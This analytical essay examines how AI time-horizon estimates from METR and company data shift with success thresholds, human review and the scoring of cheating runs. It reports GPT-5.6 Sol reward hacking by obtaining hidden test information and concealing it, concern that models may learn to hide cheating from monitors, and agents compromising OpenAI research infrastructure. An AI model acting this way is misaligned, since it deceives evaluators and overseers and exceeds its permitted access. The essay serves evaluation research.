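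Even a real difference of this kind wouldn't show that reviewers reject a larger share of newer models' passing patches. If reviewers always reject half of the patches that pass the tests, and the pass rate by tests rises from 40 to 80 percent in a year, the pass rate by review rises from 20 to 40 percent. The rate by review rises 20 points less, although the share rejected hasn't changed.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

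#### Horizons from the maintainers' decisions

METR fitted success curves to both sets of marks, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each issue takes a person. The ratios in the table are approximate because most come from rounded horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
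| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 |

At face value, the penalty grows from 2 to 7 or more. METR's central estimate of the doubling time is 9.8 months longer by maintainer review than by tests, but the 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer. METR considers the interval too wide to take the estimate seriously, and trusts only the finding that horizons are much longer by tests than by maintainer review.

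Part of the problem is that SWE-bench gives task lengths as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, which METR converts to a single value of 30 minutes. Under maintainer review, most models' horizons are only a few minutes long, and the benchmark has little data on tasks that short. If maintainers reject half of the passing patches even on very short tasks, these models have no 50% horizon. The fit still produces one because a logistic curve must approach 100% as tasks get shorter.

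The sevenfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also be too large. METR seems to have fitted these curves to the maintainers' raw decisions, without adjusting for the human-written patches the maintainers also rejected. Half of the human acceptance rate is 34 percent, so the corrected 50% horizon would be where the raw curve falls to 34 percent. With a slope of 0.86, this correction would roughly double the horizon based on maintainer review and reduce the gap from 7 to about 3, though the slope on SWE-bench may well be different.

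The two METR studies suggest that the penalty may grow with the size of the job. In the SWE-bench study, the human patches changed about 17 lines of code on average, and maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. In the 2025 study, the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and METR's staff rejected all four AI submissions that had passed. But the studies had different reviewers and requirements, and four submissions is a very small sample.

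### First submissions and finished work

Human developers rarely get a patch accepted on the first try either, and they revise it after receiving comments. The human patches in METR's study had already been through that process, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

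This is a good reason not to read the results as a comparison between AI and human developers, but a weaker reason to doubt the lower horizons. A time horizon measures what a model delivers on its own, and someone who has to write review comments is still doing part of the work. The rejected patches may be quick to repair, but so are many runs that fail an automatic test.

METR suggests measuring how long an AI and a person each take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. Such a study would show how much of the penalty disappears after a round of comments. If newer models make better use of feedback, the penalty would shrink faster in practice than for first submissions.

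### Workers' grades on labour-market tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has much more data on human judgement. The MIT team took more than 6,000 job tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, wrote realistic examples of them, and had 41 language models answer the examples. People with experience of the work graded the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them, giving more than 60,000 grades in total.

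An answer graded 7 is just good enough to use without edits. An 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Since the answers and graders are the same at every cut-off, the data isolate the effect of a stricter criterion better than METR's studies do.

| Grade needed to pass | Success rate, all models | Fall in log-odds when tasks are ten times longer | Doubling time, leading models | Time for the failure rate to halve |
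|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 60% | 0.27 | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 or more | 49.7% | 0.26 | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 | 27% | 0.21 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

The last two columns seem to contradict each other. As the criterion gets stricter, the doubling time gets shorter, which looks like faster progress, while the failure rate takes longer to halve. The explanation is in how each figure is calculated. Mertens and colleagues assume that the log-odds of success rise by a fixed amount δ each month and fall by β for every tenfold increase in task length, so that:

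doubling time = β × log₁₀ 2 / δ

When β is small, the success curve is nearly flat, so a slight rise moves the point where it crosses a given success rate far to the right. Judging by the slopes for all models together, the flatter curve at grade 9 accounts for roughly half of the drop from 2.7 to 1.6 months, and a faster rise in the log-odds accounts for the rest.

The time for the failure rate to halve depends on the success rate as well as on δ, because the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of the failures when fewer answers pass. If log-odds rise by 0.4 a year, failures fall at a rate that would halve them in about 2.9 years when the success rate is 60 percent, but in about 6.4 years when it is 27 percent.

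Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, because when success depends only weakly on task length, the time horizon can double very quickly while the success rate barely rises. This seems right for their data, where the slope is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, far below the 0.25 that METR requires before it treats a time horizon as meaningful.

Their curves, converted into horizons, give a 50% horizon of roughly 100 hours for all the models together if a pass means a grade of 7 or more, and under 3 hours if it means 8 or more. With a cut-off of 9, the curve doesn't reach 50% on any task longer than a second. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 8 divides the horizon by almost 40, although the success rate falls by only 10 percentage points.

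The data show little sign that requiring a higher grade reduces the pass rate proportionally more on longer tasks. According to the fitted curves, 67 percent of answers to 15-minute tasks get at least a 7, and 32 percent get a 9. For 40-hour tasks, which are 160 times as long, the figures are 53 and 23 percent. The share of usable answers (those with at least a 7) that also get a 9 therefore falls only from 47 to 43 percent.

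Newer models don't seem to lose more under the stricter grades either. At all three cut-offs, the leading models of 2025 did better than those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The horizon penalty for requiring a 9 shrinks over time because the horizon at that grade doubles faster. But the curves are so flat that this is better evidence that the penalty isn't growing than that it is shrinking.

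The paper projects that if the trend continues, 88 to 97 percent of answers will earn at least a 7 by 2030, and 78 to 91 percent will earn a 9. It describes this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

These results may not apply to tasks like METR's. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words, so the models didn't have to search through files, run programs or recover from mistakes. A job that takes a person a week may be much easier in this form. They doubt that errors in task length explain their flat curves, because the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, and think the different kind of work is a more likely reason. Their study compares lenient and strict human judgement but has no automatic scores, so it doesn't show how either relates to automatic tests.

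### Tasks that only people can judge

If companies train models mainly to pass automatic tests, software time horizons measured by such tests could grow faster than horizons measured by human review. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, works best when a program can check the result. Newsroom America notes that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

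METR raised this possibility in 2025 but also saw reasons for doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made decent progress on documentation and code quality without finishing the job, so these skills might be improving at a similar pace but with a delay, which would be a constant penalty. Companies may also be able to use AI judges to reward work that tests can't score. The improvement in code quality from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this hopeful view, though it is only one comparison between two models.

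In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. When no run passes, researchers can't estimate a 50% horizon, so there is no doubling time to compare with the one from automatic tests.

Once some of this work passes, the result will depend on who judges it. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a task was done well. The maintainers, for example, rejected a third of the human patches that their colleagues had merged. To calculate a horizon for such tasks, METR would also need to know how often its reviewers accept good human work.

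## Runs that pass by cheating

A run can also pass automatic scoring without doing the task properly. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating, also known as reward hacking, as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better result. From one set of runs, METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

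Cheating can succeed because a scoring program usually checks only the result. Suppose the task is to write a program that handles any valid input, and the scorer tests it on 20 hidden examples. A model that finds out what the examples are can write code that handles only those 20 and get the same mark as a real solution. In the runs METR describes, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests for one task and the expected answer for another.

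### How METR finds cheating runs

METR looks for cheating after the runs finish and before it fits the success curve. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores. Under METR's standard rule, a cheating run counts as a failure. Each model has nearly 1,400 runs to screen, six on each of 228 tasks.

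A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating, since it sometimes includes a plan to get around the rules. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning.

Mistakes in judging which runs cheated change the estimated horizon. For the stronger version of the invented model, missing one cheating run on the eight-hour task would raise the 50% horizon from about 7 hours to 9.7, while wrongly rejecting one honest pass would lower it to 5.5.

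Missed cheating could become a bigger problem as models improve. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and considers it reassuring that OpenAI and METR could detect them. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. Runs with undetected cheating count as passes, so a model that became better at hiding its cheating would have a longer measured time horizon even if it were no better at long tasks.

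### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release and published the results in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The table gives the 50% horizon under three counting rules. The last column shows how many doublings separate each estimate from the standard one, calculated as log₂(71/11.3) and log₂(270/11.3).

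| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 2.7 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | At least 4.6 |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. The estimate of over 270 hours is about nine times that long, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes it as nearly seven full-time work weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

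The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the standard one. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is probably about 5 or 6 times its 80% horizon, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 7 times as long under automatic tests as under maintainer review. The treatment of cheating therefore changes GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon more than the success threshold changes Opus 4.6's or the grading method changes Sonnet 4.5's.

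The published intervals don't include this uncertainty because METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but always scores them by the same rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the estimate might change with different tasks and runs if cheating always counts as failure, and 71 hours falls outside it.

METR doubts that the model is far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model's ability, but it partly assumes that the trend continues, so the judgement can't also count as new evidence for the trend.

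OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a few long tasks change the result so much

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are at least that long, according to The Decoder. Those five tasks account for 30 runs in total. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated on every run of those tasks.

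A task on which a model cheats in all six runs contributes six failures under the standard rule, six passes if cheating counts as success, and nothing if METR discards the runs. Because all six results change together, a decision about one task can have a large effect.

The effect is larger for a stronger model. Suppose both versions of the invented model cheat on one run of the four-hour task and two runs of the eight-hour task. The weaker version has four honest failures on each of these tasks, while the stronger version has only one on each. Refitting the curves gives these horizons:

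| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Weaker version, 50% horizon | Stronger version, 50% horizon | Stronger version, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 85 minutes | 7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Discard | 87 minutes | 14 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Count as successes | 131 minutes | 26 hours | 6.5 hours |

If the three runs count as successes instead of failures, the weaker version's 50% horizon rises by about half and the stronger version's almost quadruples. The weaker version still fails most of its runs on both long tasks, which keeps its curve below 50% there. The stronger version passes five of six runs even at eight hours, so its success rate doesn't fall to 50% on any task in the set. Its 26-hour horizon comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

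The stronger version's 80% horizon only about doubles, because it stays within the range of task lengths. A higher success threshold can therefore make a horizon less sensitive to how cheating is treated, but does not remove the effect.

Honest passes can have a similar effect when tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an important range of task lengths in the older suite contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. One or two more successes there would raise a model's horizon significantly, and a company could get them by training its model on many similar tasks. The post doesn't accuse AI companies of doing this to improve their place on METR's chart, since they have other reasons to train on such work. But the resulting passes would break no rules, so METR's checks for cheating would not remove them, even if the model did not improve at other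 kinds of work.

### What each counting rule assumes

How to score cheating runs depends partly on what the time horizon is used for. A company estimating how much usable work a model will deliver has little use for a program that does nothing but pass the hidden tests. Someone assessing the model's dangers may care more about what it could do if it stopped cheating, or about its skill at getting around restrictions.

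To estimate what a model could do without cheating, a researcher has to guess how each cheating run would have ended otherwise. On the eight-hour task, the stronger invented model has three honest passes, two cheating runs and one honest failure. Each rule gives the correct honest success rate under a different assumption:

| If the model had not cheated | Honest success rate | Rule that gives this rate |
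|---|---|---|
| Both cheating runs would have failed | 3 of 6, or 50% | Count as failures |
| They would have passed as often as the other runs | 3 of 4, or 75% | Discard |
| Both would have passed | 5 of 6, or 83% | Count as successes |

#### Counting cheating as failure

METR's standard rule measures how often the model completes the task by permitted means. If that is the question, there is no need to guess what would have happened without the cheating. The rule also keeps the horizon tied to human working time.

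Counting cheating runs as failures can understate a model's ability. A model may take a forbidden shortcut on a task it could have completed honestly, especially if the shortcut is easier. If its developer later trained it to stop cheating, its measured time horizon would rise even if its skill had not improved.

METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Telling the model more clearly not to cheat might raise the standard horizon by getting it to attempt the work honestly. The 11.3-hour estimate therefore partly reflects how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves under one set of instructions.

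#### Discarding the runs

Discarding cheating runs, rather than counting them as passes or failures, is fair only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise have succeeded. If a model cheats mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes more of its likely failures and makes its success rate too high. The success rate will be too low if the model cheats mainly on tasks it could easily have completed.

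The same problem applies to whole tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on every run of several long tasks, so METR can't tell how often it would succeed on them without cheating. If those tasks were unusually hard for the model, leaving them out would make the horizon too long. The extremely wide interval reflects the lost data, but not the possible bias from losing these particular tasks.

#### Counting cheating as success

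Counting cheating as success measures how well a model does under automatic scoring. This helps someone who wants to predict a model's performance on a benchmark with no checks for cheating, or to know how far a company could be misled by relying on the score alone. Finding a flaw in a test environment can also take skill, and in cybersecurity that skill is worth measuring for its own sake.

When a model passes by cheating, the task's length doesn't reflect the work the model did. A task might take a person 20 hours to complete honestly but have a flaw that a person could exploit in ten minutes. Passing by exploiting the flaw doesn't show whether the model can do 20 hours of work. The estimate of more than 270 hours is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can do tasks that long, even setting aside the shortage of long tasks.

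If METR found every cheating run, the horizons under the standard and success rules would roughly bracket the one the model would have had without cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that range runs from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, which is too wide to be very useful. METR's standard rule is still the best of the three for a published horizon, because it clearly measures permitted work and doesn't count work the model hasn't done. But when a model cheats often, the estimates under the other two rules should appear beside it, as they do in METR's report.

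### Preventing cheating and comparing models

Repairing the tasks would reduce the need to choose between these rules. But GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated on TH1.1 after METR had fixed or removed the tasks it knew were easy to exploit. If METR repairs a task after a new model exploits it, METR also has to run that model again and may have to retest older models to keep the comparison fair.

When people judge the result, as METR's staff did with the AI-designed evaluations in the November 2026 update, a model has no scoring program to exploit. The judges could still miss a fabricated result, so they would also need to check how the model produced it.

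Cheating was already common enough to matter before GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 50% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are well inside the suite's range of task lengths, so a few cheating runs on the longest tasks would probably have changed those horizons much less than they changed GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026, is a closer comparison. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith gives it a horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure, and suggests that its higher score came from gaming the test. The article is weak evidence for the exact number because it repeats an observer's figures and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long an AI can operate on its own.

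If newer models cheat more, or cheat more on the long tasks that determine their horizons, whether cheating counts as success will also affect the doubling time. Suppose the horizon for permitted work doubles every 4 months for 24 months, or 6 times. If counting cheating as success adds 4.6 doublings to the last model's horizon and none to the first's, the total rises to 10.6 doublings and the doubling time falls to about 2.3 months.

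The rule can determine which models count toward the trend, because METR fits the line only to frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol would not affect the line at 11.3 hours, just short of Claude Opus 4.6, but at 71 hours it would be far ahead and could make the recent trend much steeper.

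## Success rates on AI companies' own research tasks

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's staff gave the agents these tasks in their daily work. The writer Ramez Naam infers from these figures, and similar ones from Google, that the companies' 80% horizons are only minutes long, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark put them at several hours. Differences in how the two kinds of data define task length and success could explain most of that gap. There is only weak evidence that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly.

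### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, covers January to July. A comment in an online discussion of it describes the data as a random 2 percent of conversations from those months. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines each case, to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take.

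OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50 percent (40 of 80), but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent.

The September figures count a task as a success even if a researcher stepped in along the way. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts a task as a success in its main figures only if the agent finishes without human help. For example, if agents succeed on 60 percent of tasks with help available, and half of those successes needed it, the rate without help is 30 percent. On a success curve with a slope of 0.86, that drop shortens the horizon by a factor of about four.

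According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were completing only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. These can both be true because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate.

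Success also varies widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

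Anthropic's main published figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which can't be converted into a time horizon. That share was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

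### Horizons implied by OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's main November figures give success rates for two ranges of task length. That is just enough to draw a logistic curve for each month:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths used here are the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In March, the odds of success on the longer tasks were half those on the shorter ones, which gives a slope of 1.0. In October, they were lower by a factor of only 1.6, which gives a slope of 0.66. The next table shows the horizons on these two curves and on a pair of curves that share the average slope of 0.83.

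| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

Given the same success rates, the 80% horizon has hardly grown with separate slopes but doubles every three and a half months with a shared slope, about as fast as the horizons on METR's benchmark.

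The 80% horizons are all far below two hours, where these data begin, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. They are also very sensitive to small errors. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the separate curves would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to 6. The doubling time of the 50% horizon would hardly change.

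### Naam's comparison with METR's benchmark

OpenAI's charts contain more than these four numbers, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' success rates to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data show to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment and the comparison with METR are his own.

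The 16 minutes in the table above match Naam's figure only by coincidence, because that calculation makes no such adjustment and uses only two ranges of task length.

Naam then compares these horizons with what METR's benchmark would predict. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The predictions are roughly 6 hours for Google, or 41 times its horizon, and roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, or 33 times its horizon.

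Part of the gap therefore depends on the extrapolation, but the gap is still large without the rule of thumb. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 27 times his figure for Google and 15 times the one for OpenAI. This isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because Mythos is another company's model from earlier in the year.

### Why horizons on real work are shorter

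Company researchers know their own code and tools, but METR's contractors would not. On METR's own code, outsiders were 5 to 18 times slower than staff. If the same is true at OpenAI, and OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a 16-minute OpenAI task could take a METR contractor from 80 minutes to almost 5 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

Naam acknowledges this problem but argues that the difference between general programmers and experts, which he puts at up to tenfold, is too small to explain the gaps. He is right if that is the only difference. It also isn't clear that the full tenfold applies, because OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated times for an outside programmer, this difference would explain much less of the gap.

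The pass criterion also differs, because METR's benchmark mostly relies on automatic scoring, while a researcher needs a result they can use in an ongoing project. Maintainer review shortened Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon by a factor of roughly 3 to 7. A factor of 10 for expertise and 3 for the pass criterion would account for nearly all of a 33-fold gap. But nobody has measured either factor on OpenAI's tasks, and OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer. TechRadar notes that work the agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

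Requests that nobody could complete as written cap the success rate, which is a particular problem at high thresholds. The table shows how much such requests would shorten each horizon if the success curve for the remaining requests had a slope of 0.86.

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
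| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No 80% horizon |

METR tries to remove tasks like these from its suite, while a company's records include whatever people asked for. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, but at the 80 percent threshold a small error in the estimated share of bad requests can change the result severalfold. He appears to have adjusted only the OpenAI figure, so the difference between 9 and 16 minutes doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more reliable than Google's.

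Errors in the estimated human times probably matter less. Suppose 80 percent of OpenAI's estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, which is about the accuracy METR found for its own researchers' estimates. With a true slope of 0.86, random errors of that size would shorten the 80% horizon by about a quarter. If 80 percent were only within a factor of ten, the errors would cut the horizon by about half. Random errors can't come close to explaining a 33-fold gap, although a classifier that consistently underestimated human times could explain it.

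The work itself may also be harder for AI. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that the tasks in METR's benchmark are better defined than real work, need less knowledge of an existing project, and involve no back-and-forth with a person. Kwa also reported that horizons are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A gap of 33 or 41 times between two kinds of work would therefore not be unusual.

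For these reasons, the company data are good evidence that METR's time horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job a researcher can hand over to an AI, but much weaker evidence that METR has mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful to people who check their work. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

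### Whether horizons on real work are growing more slowly

Naam's claim about growth matters more than his claim about the gap. If benchmark and real-world horizons both double every four months, a 33-fold gap puts real-world horizons about 20 months behind. If real-world horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps getting longer.

A constant difference in expertise or pass criteria can't explain slower growth, because it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. Slower growth requires something about the tasks, the staff or the models to change over time.

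In September, OpenAI reported that its staff were giving agents more high-level and longer work. If staff also choose harder tasks of the same length as models improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. More ambiguous requests would have a similar effect, especially on the 80% horizon. For example, if the underlying horizon doubles in four months while the share of impossible requests grows from 5% to 10%, the measured 80% horizon grows by only a quarter, which corresponds to a doubling time of about a year. The measured 50% horizon still doubles every five months.

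But changes in delegation can also make progress look too fast. OpenAI warns that part of the increase in success rates may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. They may have learned which jobs agents do well, for example. The September report found a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the work with the 79 percent success rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the only tasks were monitoring and serving code. Raising monitoring from 10 to 40 percent of tasks would then raise the overall success rate from 30 to 47 percent, even if agents got no better at either.

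The rule about human help could also affect the trend. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. A researcher watching four agents has less time to correct each one. Some tasks that once counted as failures because a researcher stepped in might now count as successes, and others might fail without a timely correction.

Unusual disruptions also occurred between June and October, the period Naam uses for his growth comparison. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after agents compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. In August, it limited its new Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI describes how these events affected computing use but not how they affected agents' success rates. The new restrictions could have made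 some jobs harder for agents or kept researchers from using the strongest model on them.

Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend. OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's index by 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, these rates imply that the 80% horizon should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, or only about once from June to October. An error of a few percentage points in the success rates could hide most of that change, as the example with 32 and 35 percent shows.

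Real-world horizons may still be growing more slowly. Kwa points out that it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because companies train models on similar ones. That overestimate could be growing. According to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, as summarized by The Rundown AI, Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

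Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. OpenAI's success rates rose from March to October, with the odds of success nearly tripling on two-to-four-hour tasks and growing 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. For a fairer test of Naam's claim, OpenAI could run each new model on a fixed sample of past requests and have people judge the results by the same rules. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the trend.

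## How these choices move the date for month-long tasks

A stricter success threshold or pass criterion shortens every horizon, so the trend takes longer to reach month-long tasks. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the date by about eight months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 16 months if they double every seven months.

### Why a month

Kwa and colleagues define a month as about 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock. A calendar month has about 720 hours, so using that figure would make the target more than four times as long.

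"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" gives two reasons for choosing a month. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees finish learning their jobs and become productive. An AI with a month-long horizon might therefore be able to learn a company's code and habits as a new employee does, and then do work that depends on that knowledge.

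The horizon is a weaker requirement than Ngo's because it allows the model to fail half the time. Kwa and colleagues also note that their forecast is about software tasks, not the general system Ngo described.

The date also depends on whose working time defines a month-long task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, so a month of a contractor's work might take someone who already knows the project only one to four days.

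### The 2025 extrapolation

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to 167 hours and got a central date of mid-2029. The 80% confidence interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives a range that ends in mid-2031.

To see how much the date depended on their data and methods, the researchers varied one source of error at a time, recalculating the date for 10,000 random variations of each. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, tried different task weights and amounts of regularization, and multiplied the task lengths by random factors to imitate the variation in human times.

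The largest change Kwa and colleagues describe came from the choice of years. A trend based only on models from 2024 and 2025 gave about a 50% chance that AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2026 or 2027, roughly two years earlier than the central estimate. They had little confidence in that result because it used only seven models.

None of these variations changed the 50 percent threshold or the rule for passing a run. With a horizon ratio of 5 and the same growth rate, requiring 80 percent success delays the central date by about 16 months, from mid-2029 to late 2030.

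The interval also left out what the authors considered the main uncertainties, which were whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work. The trend has since run faster. With a doubling time of 207 days, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by May 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours.

### The delay rule

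Suppose the horizon under a lenient rule is h today and doubles every D months. After t months it is h × 2^(t/D). If a stricter rule always divides the horizon by k, the stricter horizon reaches a month when the lenient one reaches k months. The extra growth takes log₂(k) doublings, so:

delay = D × log₂(k)

The delay doesn't depend on today's horizon or on whether the target is a week, a month or a year.

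The table applies the rule with the newest doubling time, the 3.6 months that Faisal reports, and with METR's original seven months.

| Stricter choice | Factor k | Doublings | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50%, typical ratio | 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Maintainers' review instead of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 2.8 | 10 months | 20 months |
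| 80% success instead of 50%, METR's standard fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Cheating runs fail instead of pass, GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 24 | At least 4.6 | At least 17 months | At least 32 months |

Doubling the ratio from 5 to 10 adds one doubling time to the delay. Whether the horizon ratio of recent models is 5 or 10 has long been disputed, but the difference moves the date by less than four months at the faster rate.

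Faster growth shortens the delay between reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching it at 80%, because horizons grow by the same factor in less time. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online post from early 2026, suggested that models will soon succeed 80% of the time on tasks they now complete 50% of the time. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon and both grow tenfold a year, the delay is about eight months.

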